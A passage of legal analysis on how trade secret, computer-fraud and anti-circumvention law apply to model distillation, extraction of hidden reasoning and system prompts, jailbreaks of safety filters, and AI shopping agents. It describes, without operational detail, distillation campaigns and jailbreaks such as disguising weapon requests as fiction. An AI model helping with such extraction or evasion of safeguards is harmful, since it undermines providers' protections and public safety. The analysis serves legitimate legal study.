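On September 30, OpenAI published more direct evidence in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an effort to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it works through a task. The operators got the models to reproduce this text in readable form without breaking its encryption. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July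 24 and 25. The number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign.

The campaign began in the same month that Sokhansanj's article appeared, and OpenAI announced it almost three months later. If OpenAI's account is right, distillers have obtained the kind of material that he said would change the analysis. OpenAI described the campaign as a breach of its terms of service, but a trade secret claim would now also be plausible.

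The hidden text seems valuable. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises a test in which OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks. The models that learned from exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from summaries. A court would want this comparison because it shows that the hidden text is worth more than the summaries customers can already see.

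Either side could use OpenAI's figures to argue about whether it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. A defendant would cite the first figure to argue that OpenAI guarded the secret badly. OpenAI could answer that it encrypted the text, banned the accounts and fixed the bug, and that the law does not require perfect security.

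A distiller could also argue that the reasoning belongs to the customer. O'Shei complains that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. If a provider's contract assigns all output to the customer without saying whether that includes hidden reasoning, the distiller can say that it bought the text. The provider could prevent this by excluding hidden reasoning from its definition of output.

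The claim would cover only the hidden reasoning texts and whatever the distiller gained from them. A single text about a school algebra problem is worth almost nothing, so the provider would have to show that thousands of them together reveal something valuable about its methods. *Compulife* is more useful to the provider here than it is for ordinary answers, because customers had no permission to see even one hidden text. But a campaign might collect millions of ordinary answers and only some thousands of hidden texts, and the provider would have to separate what the distiller gained from each.

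### *xAI v. OpenAI* and the difficulty of proof

A company can have a real trade secret and still fail to show that a rival was responsible for its loss. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI and had allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. xAI sued OpenAI the next month. Eight employees had left xAI for OpenAI around the same time, and a second engineer had allegedly copied source code.

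Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She found that xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that some US courts will infer that an employee who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California courts refuse to infer this because it would restrict people's freedom to change jobs.

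xAI had also weakened its case by winning an early court order that temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI. OpenAI had withdrawn its offer, and since Li never started there, xAI had no basis for saying that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Lin let xAI amend its complaint but refused to give it six months to look for more evidence. She thought xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On June 15 she dismissed the amended complaint for good. She held that asking a job candidate about past projects is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that xAI also failed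 to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

A provider suing a distiller would have some advantages over xAI. Its servers record each account's prompts and outputs, so it can prove what the user acquired without examining the distiller's model. Improper acquisition is enough for liability, even if the provider can't prove use. The distiller's researchers also query the model on their employer's behalf, whereas xAI's engineers allegedly took files from xAI when they were about to leave.

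The provider would still have to show who was behind the accounts. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson found no technical evidence for this in OpenAI's statement. OpenAI said it was withholding further details "for security reasons". In a lawsuit, OpenAI would have to produce evidence that Moonshot's lawyers could examine. It would also have to show that the DTSA covers what a Chinese company did from abroad.

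Whether a defendant used a trade secret affects damages, but use is hard to prove with a language model. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for signs visible from outside. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a judge granted a preliminary injunction against a self-driving car company partly because an expert thought the company could not have developed its technology independently in ten weeks. In an earlier software case, a competitor's product had the same odd bugs as the original. But AI companies release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement may be weak evidence of use.

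Shared mistakes are not conclusive either, because DeepSeek's model could have learned them from OpenAI answers that other people had posted online, without DeepSeek querying OpenAI at all. A provider could strengthen the evidence by planting distinctive errors in the answers it sends to suspicious accounts and checking whether a rival's model repeats them.

### Safety restrictions without a secret

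Trade secret law gives a provider almost no help against a user who evades its safeguards to get prohibited outputs. If the user gets instructions for a weapon, the information came from the model's training data and is not the provider's secret. If he generates a sexual image of his neighbour, the image did not exist before he asked for it, so it was not a secret the provider held. Breaking a rule or tricking a safeguard might show improper means, but the provider must still show that he acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret.

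The provider would have a stronger claim if the user extracted the safeguard itself, such as an unpublished list of the signs that a filter looks for. That list would have economic value because a competitor could save money by copying it. Even so, the provider would be suing over the list, not the weapon. If the user found by ordinary experiment that a certain phrasing gets past the filter, he could argue in his defense that he had reverse engineered it.

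Hidden reasoning is the one case where protecting a provider's secret may also protect public safety. According to O'Shei, OpenAI justifies hiding exact reasoning partly by the risk that revealing it would help others build models for offensive hacking. An injunction that stopped a distiller from using stolen reasoning might slow the development of such models. But the provider would need the same evidence whatever the reasoning was about, because the DTSA requires a secret to have economic value, not to be dangerous.

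Relying on secrecy also has a drawback for safety. A provider strengthens its trade secret claim by limiting who sees its system prompts and filters, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what the model has been told to do. When Anthropic publishes a system prompt, it gives up any trade secret in that text, but anyone can then read it and compare it with how Claude behaves.

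## Computer fraud statutes and unauthorised access

The main US statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), protects computers, so a provider can use it without having a trade secret. Like the DTSA, it also covers people who never accepted the provider's terms, and copyright law doesn't preempt it. But the provider has to show that the defendant got into its system without permission, and most people who break a usage policy have an account.

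### What the CFAA requires

The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but since 1994 it has also allowed private lawsuits. Its most relevant provision covers anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. A protected computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means any computer on the internet. A model's answers are information, so a provider should have little trouble showing that a user obtained information from a protected computer. Separate provisions cover people who damage a computer or traffic in passwords.

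In most civil suits the plaintiff must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The loss can include the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, and revenue lost because a service went down. It probably doesn't include sales lost to a rival's model, because the Supreme Court has described the loss the Act covers as technological harm, such as corrupted files.

A provider that has investigated thousands of fraudulent accounts will easily have spent the $5,000 minimum. In the evader's case, four hours of staff time cost the provider $300, and at that rate reaching the minimum would take about 67 hours. The minimum doesn't apply if the offence threatened public health or safety, as an attempt to make a nerve agent might. In either case, the provider must still prove unauthorised access.

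### *Van Buren* and the closed gate

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a licence plate database in return for money. His department allowed such searches only for police work, but the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that he had used valid credentials on his patrol car's computer. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it didn't matter.

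The majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down". A person either can or can't enter a computer, and once inside, either can or can't enter a particular area, such as a file, folder or database. The government wanted the Act to cover people who enter an open area for a forbidden purpose. The majority thought this would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals, since many employers forbid personal use of work computers and many websites forbid false names.

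The Court did not decide whether a gate must be technical or can also be a contract or policy. Another footnote suggests that the test is about authentication, meaning whether a user's credentials let them past the gate. Lower courts have mostly looked for a technical barrier. Proskauer quotes a Third Circuit ruling that, "absent evidence of code-based hacking", employers cannot use the CFAA against current employees who break workplace computer policies.

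A usage policy is largely a list of forbidden purposes. A customer who asks Claude to write a phishing email has broken his contract, but under *Van Buren* he has generally not committed a computer crime, because Anthropic gave him access to Claude.

### Revoked permission and public pages

A provider is in a stronger position once it has told someone to stop accessing its service. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and in 2008 it used that access to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

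In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that users' permission may initially have been enough to authorise Power's access to Facebook's computers, but not after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can turn him away even though the friend wants him to have the jewellery inside. The court also said that breaking a website's terms does not by itself create liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The trial judge later awarded Facebook about $80,000 and a permanent injunction.

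LinkedIn sent a similar letter to hiQ, a data analytics firm that was copying its members' public profiles. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone with a web browser can see. Nobody needs permission to view such pages, so a letter cannot revoke it. LinkedIn still won in the end. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles, and hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

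Most commercial models require a login, which puts their providers closer to Facebook's position than to LinkedIn's. But in 2024 OpenAI began letting people use a basic version of ChatGPT without an account, and a lab that collected outputs that way could argue that it had done no more than hiQ did.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for users, including inside their password-protected Amazon accounts. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to add an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

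Amazon seemed to have a good case under *Power Ventures*, because its customers had given the assistant access but Amazon had clearly refused it. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco agreed and granted a preliminary injunction, although she thought the question was close. She reasoned that Perplexity had entered the accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

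On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

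The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is a company and does count as a person, but it did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. It also noted that the earlier court had assumed that Power was the one gaining access.

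The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser. The digital rights group EFF, whose brief the court praised for its technical explanation, welcomed this part of the ruling because large companies often use the CFAA to threaten developers of useful tools.

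Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm was also weak. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, it included the worry that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. The court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

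The court kept its ruling narrow: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) argues that the court replaced a bad precedent with a better one, though it did not overrule *Power Ventures*. In comments on the post, Eric Goldman asked what the ruling meant for Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might be able to sue them instead.

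On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had ignored an earlier Ninth Circuit decision and failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact, according to MLex (2026). It also warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems. The court rejected the request on September 10. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so new evidence about how Comet works could still change the outcome.

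### Operators of transfer stations

The operator of a transfer station might also argue that its customers, rather than the operator, access the model. But unlike Perplexity, a typical station logs in and passes on prompts from its own servers, so the customer's computer never contacts the provider. Cooley thinks a company whose servers communicate directly with another company's servers could count as accessing them itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises makers of AI agents to avoid direct connections for this reason.

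Once a provider has told an operator to stop, the provider's case would look much like Facebook's against Power Ventures. It might even be stronger, because Power had permission from real Facebook users, while many of a station's accounts are registered to invented people.

The same reasoning could protect the station's customers. If access means entering a computer, a lab that sends its prompts only to the station may not have accessed the provider's computer. The CFAA also covers conspiracy, but the provider would need evidence that the lab and the operator had agreed to do something unlawful.

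An operator could try to copy Perplexity's design by giving customers a program that runs on the customers' own machines and logs in with borrowed accounts, so that the customers, not the operator, gain access. The operator might still be liable under the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords "or similar information", which could well include API keys, but that offence requires an intent to defraud.

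### The distiller's accounts

Whether the distiller breaks the CFAA depends mostly on how it gets its accounts. If it registers under its own name, and the provider lets it in because nobody checked where it was based, then collecting outputs to train a rival model breaks only a rule about purpose. Sokhansanj thinks breaking such a rule is probably not enough for liability, and *Van Buren* makes that hard to dispute.

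Giving a false name makes the lab look worse but may not change the result. If the provider asks only for a name and a working email address, the lie doesn't get the lab past a real check. The provider could reply that it would never have admitted a Chinese lab, so the lab obtained any permission by fraud. This argument would be stronger if the provider blocked connections from China and the lab used a VPN to hide its location and get around the block. Without such a block, the ban on Chinese companies is only a contract term, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether breaching such a term can make access unauthorised.

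The provider's position improves once it has banned the lab. *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* (Ambro, 2025) explains what it takes to revoke someone's permission. Jude Denis worked for a cancer charity for a week, declined to continue, and a month later began reading a board member's emails through a link the charity had left on her computer. She passed internal documents to a friend, Frances Eddings, who threatened to release them unless the charity paid. The Third Circuit threw out Eddings's CFAA convictions because the charity had taken no step to revoke Denis's access before the emails were read.

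Ambro contrasts this with *United States v. Nosal* (2016), in which a recruitment firm had cancelled the logins of former employees. They persuaded a current employee to let them use hers, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction. A lab that pays real people to open accounts for it after a ban would be in a similar position, because the account holders' consent does not replace the provider's.

But closing an account registered to an invented person may not show that the provider has banned the lab behind it. The lab could say it thought the provider objected only to that account, or to too many requests, and not to the lab itself. The provider could remove much of this doubt by telling the lab's management in writing that nobody acting for the lab may use the service. Such a letter costs almost nothing, and if the lab then opened more accounts, the provider could cite *Power Ventures*.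 Sokhansanj considers evasion of a ban a more promising basis for legal action than the distillation itself.

Instead of sending letters to revoke permission, a provider might write into its terms that permission ends automatically when a customer trains a rival model. The *Eddings* court left open whether a contract could end an employee's access in this way. But extending this idea to AI terms would turn a rule about use into a criminal prohibition, which *Van Buren* was meant to prevent.

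A provider has its clearest case when someone uses stolen credentials. In *USA v. Cuomo* (Kearse, 2025), the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of Guy Cuomo, who helped run a business that found out where debtors worked. Its employees opened accounts on New York's state website in debtors' names and began applications for unemployment benefits, using the debtors' real social security numbers. Once the state's computer showed them a debtor's latest employer, they abandoned the application. The business sold each result for about $90, and its largest customer paid just over $1 million for information on 11,294 people. When states blocked the firm's IP address, employees used a VPN.

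Cuomo argued that anyone could open an account on the site with a name and an email address, so there was "no gate blocking entry". The court agreed that opening an account required little more. But to reach the employment records, a user also had to enter a valid social security number and address, which the state required so that people could see only their own records. This was a technical gate, so the court didn't need to decide whether a contract could be one. It upheld Cuomo's 45-month sentence, of which 24 months were for identity theft.

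A lab that used a stolen API key would have even less of an excuse than Cuomo, who used other people's identity numbers, not stolen passwords. In 2022, a federal judge rejected the Capital One hacker's argument that she had authorisation because the bank's badly configured servers had given her the credentials. He compared her to a burglar who "found a key rather than smashed the window" (quoted in Nixon Peabody, 2022). Microsoft has brought a CFAA claim against people who used stolen API keys.

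*Cuomo* could also matter to specialised AI services that check who their users are. If OpenEvidence had proved that Pathway's chief medical officer registered with another health professional's identification number, it could have argued that requiring the number was a gate like New York's. Registering for an ordinary chatbot account under an invented name is more like the first step on the state website.

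### Whether a safety filter is a gate

The evader has a valid account in his own name, so a provider would have to show that he exceeded his authorised access. It could argue that its safety filter is a closed gate inside the system. The filter is software that blocks some outputs and allows others, so a court would not have to treat a contract as a gate. Someone who disguises a request for weapon instructions as fiction also knows that he is getting around the filter. Cuomo, too, got information by entering false statements into a computer.

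But Cuomo lied about who he was. Unlike a login check, a typical safety filter depends on what the user types rather than who they are. The trial judge in *Cuomo* told the jury that access is unauthorised if a user bypasses a requirement to show that they are authorised to see the information. A jailbreaker normally doesn't pretend to be an authorised person, because the provider doesn't authorise any ordinary customer to receive the forbidden answer.

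The statute's wording causes another difficulty, because a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining or altering information "in the computer" that they are not entitled to obtain or alter. A sexual image of a neighbour was not in the provider's computer until the model generated it. Weapon instructions are not stored in a separate restricted area either, since the same weights produce both them and harmless text such as recipes. Where the safeguard is trained into the model and is not a separate filter, it is even harder to identify an area of the computer that the user entered.

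A broad reading would also affect many innocent people, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests and users often get an answer by rewording them. If every refusal counted as a closed gate, a chemistry student who reworded a refused question could be committing a federal crime. The Ninth Circuit used the rule of lenity to protect people who shop with an AI browser, and it would have at least as much reason to use it here. The argument that a filter is a gate will probably fail for an ordinary jailbreak.

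A provider would have a stronger claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against a user who extracts text it stores but keeps from customers, such as a system prompt, than against one who gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The system prompt is already in the computer, and ordinary customers are not entitled to see it. Extracting hidden reasoning might support a claim for the same reason.

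Providers can make the CFAA more useful for safety by restricting their riskiest features to verified users. Suppose a provider keeps a version of its model with fewer biological safeguards on a separate service, and admits only researchers whose credentials it has verified. Someone who logs in with a real biologist's details has bypassed a gate much like the one in *Cuomo*. The provider doesn't have to prove a harmful purpose, because he has bypassed the gate whether he wants to design a vaccine or a weapon.

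The CFAA can also support a ban on a dangerous user. If the provider tells him that he may never use the service again and he returns with a new email address, the provider can rely on *Power Ventures*, which it couldn't do when he first used the jailbreak. It would still have to prove $5,000 in loss or a threat to public health or safety, and it would have no CFAA claim if he switched to a downloaded model on his own machine.

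### State and British law

State statutes can apply more broadly. California's computer crime law has no $5,000 minimum, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. These differences did not help Amazon, because the provision it used still applies only to a person who gains or causes unauthorised access. Another provision covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and "without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" its data. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that this provision can cover someone who logs in with a valid password and then misuses the information.

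On that reading, even a distiller with an honest account might be liable in California. The distiller would reply that it had permission to copy its outputs because the provider gave customers the rights to them. It could also argue that copyright law preempts the claim. The provider could sue the evader over a smaller loss, but it would still have to persuade a judge that a newly generated answer was the provider's data.

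Texas law is broader in a different way. Its statute forbids access without the owner's "effective consent", and consent is not effective if someone obtained it by deception or used it for a purpose other than the one the owner gave it for. Read literally, this covers both a lab that gains access under a false name and a customer who uses a jailbreak. It would also criminalise much of the ordinary rule-breaking that worried the majority in *Van Buren*, so a court might read it more narrowly.

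Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The prosecution need not prove any loss, or even that the attempt succeeded. Since 2008, the offence has also covered intent to enable someone else's access. An English court might therefore be less willing than the Ninth Circuit to clear a company that supplies the instructions while its user's browser makes the connection. But the Act does not give companies a right to sue for damages, so a provider would have to persuade the police to investigate, bring a private prosecution or sue on another legal basis.

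British courts have also ruled on whether a forbidden purpose makes access unauthorised. In *DPP v. Bignell* (1997), an English court held that two police officers had not committed the offence of unauthorised access by obtaining car registration details from a police computer for private reasons, much the same result as in *Van Buren*. Two years later, the House of Lords held that an American Express employee with permission to view some customers' accounts had no authority to view others.

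A later case, *DPP v. Lennon* (2006), is more helpful to a provider. A teenager had sent his former employer millions of emails to try to overwhelm its server. The court held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a provider's consent to receive prompts does not cover those written to defeat its safeguards. But *Lennon* was about a separate offence of interfering with a computer, and a jailbreak usually leaves the provider's system working normally for everyone else.

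## Anti-circumvention law and safety filters

A customer who jailbreaks a model from his own account probably hasn't broken the CFAA, because the provider gave him access to its computer. But he has bypassed a technical barrier, which section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids if the barrier controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress added the section in 1998, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. Companies have since used it in disputes over printer ink and garage door openers, as Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) notes.

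### Three bans

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids making, offering or supplying tools and services for doing so. Section 1201(b) forbids dealing in tools that defeat copy controls. An example of a copy control is software that lets a customer play a film but not save it. Congress did not ban the act of defeating a copy control, because the copying that follows is either already an infringement or allowed by copyright law.

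A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment ...". To circumvent the measure is to decrypt the work or otherwise "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure without that authority. The measure doesn't have to be strong. In 2000 a New York judge applied the section to DVD encryption even though a Norwegian teenager had helped to break it.

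A plaintiff can choose statutory damages instead of proving its loss. These range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to Google's (2025) complaint against SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results. The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as one act. For the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, the minimum would be $4.8 million if each of the 24,000 false accounts was one act, and $3.2 billion if each of the 16 million exchanges was. SerpApi calculated that Google's theory implied at least $7.06 trillion in damages. It used this figure to argue that Congress never meant the law to apply to automated searches, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi files motion to dismiss Google's DMCA scraping lawsuit*.

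A single jailbreak would cost the user at most $2,500, but that is still far more than the nominal damages they would owe for breach of contract.

### Which safeguards control access

A written request to stay out does not control access. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a section 1201 claim against OpenAI by Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable. OpenAI's crawler had allegedly ignored the publisher's robots.txt files, which tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Stein compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign. Sookman reports that Ziff Davis then tried to add an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its crawler to disregard the files. Stein refused because the files still worked only if the crawler's maker chose to obey them. A usage policy also depends on users choosing to obey it.

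SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025 to keep bots away from its search results, is much more like a lock. It sends a small program to unfamiliar browsers. An ordinary browser runs the program and returns the right answer without the user noticing, but most bots can't produce that answer. SerpApi allegedly disguised its bots as people, solved the challenge once and shared the resulting pass with other machines.

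Reddit sued SerpApi and one of its customers, Perplexity, over Reddit posts that appear in Google's results. The defendants argued that Google's SearchGuard could not control access to pages that any person can open. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in New York rejected this argument. The judge compared SearchGuard to a facial recognition system that unlocks a house only for its residents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). By the same reasoning, a provider's check for bots or banned regions could be an access control even if most people can sign up freely.

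A login easily fits the definition, because the user must supply information in the form of a password. It is less clear whether the distiller circumvents the login. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a company had allegedly entered a competitor's system with a password issued to someone else. A New York judge held that this was not circumvention, because the company had used the login in the normal way. A California judge took the opposite view in 2010. The distiller has a stronger position than the company in *I.M.S.*, because the provider issued the passwords to the distiller, although under fictitious names.

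A rate limit restricts how much a user gets, so it is harder to call an access control. The distiller can also avoid it by logging in to another account, which raises the dispute over passwords again.

Trained refusals fit the definition poorly. The definition seems to require that someone be able to gain access with the owner's permission, by supplying information or going through a process. When a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, an ordinary customer usually can't supply anything that would get the answer. The refusal is also part of the model's weights, so the provider would have to argue that the model is both the access control and what it protects.

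A separate filter has a better chance of counting as an access control. It applies a process to each prompt or answer and lets through only text that passes. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit accepted Blizzard's Warden program as an access control for part of *World of Warcraft*. Warden scanned players' computers for bots and disconnected anyone using one. It qualified without requiring a password, so a provider could argue that its filter is the same kind of process. A defendant would answer that Warden controlled who could play, whereas a filter blocks particular requests, such as one for bomb instructions, from a customer who can still make others.

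### The work behind the filter

Even if a safety filter counts as an access control, anti-circumvention law protects it only when it controls access to a copyrighted work. In Google's suit against SerpApi, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held on July 20, 2026 that SearchGuard doesn't meet this requirement where Google's results contain nothing copyrighted, and she permanently dismissed that part of the case. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) adds that she accepted Google's allegations of circumvention and its right to sue.

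In its next brief, SerpApi (2026) grouped "AI-generated Gemini answers" with links as material Google could no longer claim. This is the defendant's description, but it follows from the rule that copyright requires a human author. If a model's ordinary answers have no copyright, a filter that blocks some of them doesn't control access to a protected work. Breaking the encryption on OpenAI's hidden reasoning would be a standard example of circumvention, except that a machine wrote the text, so it has the same copyright problem.

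Some outputs contain other people's copyrighted work, such as memorised song lyrics. A filter that blocks those lyrics would guard a protected work, but the provider would need authority from the songs' owners. Google had this difficulty with the licensed images that appear beside some of its results. Its amended complaint relied on agreements with Reddit and two unnamed companies, and on its own privacy policy. The complaint's only examples of protected content were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays, and SerpApi pointed out that the Ruth picture dated from 1921 and was in the public domain.

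On November 9, Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four sources of authority and gave Google until November 30 to try again. Schwartz stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) that the judge did not rule that scraping is lawful.

The New York judge had ruled more favorably for Reddit on the same system. Reddit (2026) argued that a copyright owner does not need any role in designing or running the measure. The judge held that broad permission to control access was enough, and that Reddit had described the relevant terms of its agreement with Google. Reddit had an advantage over Google because it could sue over tens of thousands of posts and comments it had written itself. Both rulings concern allegations that neither plaintiff has yet had to prove.

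These cases favour AI companies whose services are built on licensed human writing. A company whose medical chatbot shows subscribers extracts from a journal, under a contract requiring it to keep bots out, could bring a claim much like Reddit's. The developer of a general-purpose model could not bring such a claim over a filter that blocks weapon instructions. Section 1201 may therefore protect filters that prevent the copying of song lyrics better than filters that block instructions for making nerve agents.

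### The provider's own software

OpenEvidence offered another answer in its 2025 complaint against Pathway Medical, claiming that the protected works were its chatbot's answers, its source code and its other software. It said the measures guarding them were passwords, account blocks, checks on health professionals' identification numbers, and the "defenses and rejections" built into its code. This theory would solve the problem of authority, because a provider can authorise locks on its own software. People wrote at least some of that software, so copyright probably protects it.

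The main objection to applying anti-circumvention law to jailbreaks is that a jailbreak doesn't give anyone access to the source code, which stays on the provider's servers. The provider could argue that running a program remotely is a form of access. But a paying customer already has permission to run the program, and the filter controls what it produces rather than whether it runs. The program runs in much the same way whether the customer asks for a recipe or for instructions to build a bomb.

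*MDY* shows both the appeal and the limits of the theory. The Ninth Circuit divided Blizzard's game into its code, its separate images and sounds, and the live experience of moving through the game's world. Players could open the code and images on their own hard drives without passing Warden, so Warden did not control access to them. It did control access to the live experience, which depended on Blizzard's servers. A chatbot conversation is also a live experience produced by a server, but the words in a chatbot's answer have no human author, whereas Blizzard's artists and writers created the world that players saw.

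A system prompt suits the theory much better. People usually write it, the provider owns whatever copyright it has, and a user who gets past the model's refusal to reveal it obtains the actual text. The prompt would have to be original enough for copyright protection, and the one-sentence example that Pathway Medical quoted from the US Copyright Office, which tells a model to be helpful and not harmful, might not be. In the Reddit case, the judge thought the rule against copyright in short phrases applied to names and slogans of up to four words, not to passages of several sentences. A detailed prompt of several pages would probably qualify.

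The facts were still a problem for OpenEvidence's claim. If, as Pathway said, the chatbot never revealed the prompt, then its refusals had worked, and section 1201(a)(1) does not separately ban attempts. The false identification number got Pathway's chief medical officer an account, but the account gave him medical answers, not the prompt. The suit ended without a ruling on this claim. Henderson and Lemley expect the DMCA to offer model creators only "limited recourse".

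### Whether circumvention must lead to infringement

Appeals courts disagree about whether the plaintiff must also connect the circumvention to copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain, a maker of garage door openers, sued Skylink for selling a universal remote control that worked without the changing code Chamberlain's software used. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink, holding that section 1201 covers only access that has a reasonable relationship to the rights copyright protects. It found that homeowners who had bought a door opener were entitled to use the software inside it.

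*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) was about printers that rejected other companies' toner cartridges unless a chip gave the right response. Static Control sold a chip that gave that response. The Sixth Circuit found that Lexmark's check did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory. It compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front. Customers of a hosted model can't read its code or weights, so *Lexmark* is less of an obstacle to an anti-circumvention claim by OpenAI than to one by a company that publishes its model.

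In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit declined to follow *Chamberlain*. It read section 1201(a) as creating a right separate from a copyright owner's ordinary rights, so Blizzard did not have to show that the bot's users infringed anything. The court in the Reddit case did not choose between these views because it found the link that *Chamberlain* requires. Jenner & Block's *Google's Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201's Expansive Reach* describes further disagreements over who may sue and what counts as a technological measure or as circumvention.

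The disagreement between *Chamberlain* and *MDY* could be decisive for a provider with a safety restriction. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions generally infringes nobody's copyright, so an anti-circumvention claim would fail under *Chamberlain* even if the filter protected the provider's software. In California, where *MDY* applies, the provider could overcome this objection, but it would still need a copyrighted work that the filter protects.

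### European law

The EU has two sets of rules, and the stronger set, Article 6 of the 2001 Copyright Directive, does not cover ordinary software. Article 6 requires member states to prohibit dealing in circumvention tools, as well as circumvention by someone who knows or should know that they are circumventing a protection measure. It covers only measures designed to restrict acts that the rightholder has not authorised. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the EU's highest court held that these must be acts that need the rightholder's permission under copyright law, and that the protection must be proportionate. A national court should consider what people use the circumvention device for. This approach is closer to *Chamberlain* than to *MDY*, and it would make a filter against weapon instructions hard to defend as a copyright measure.

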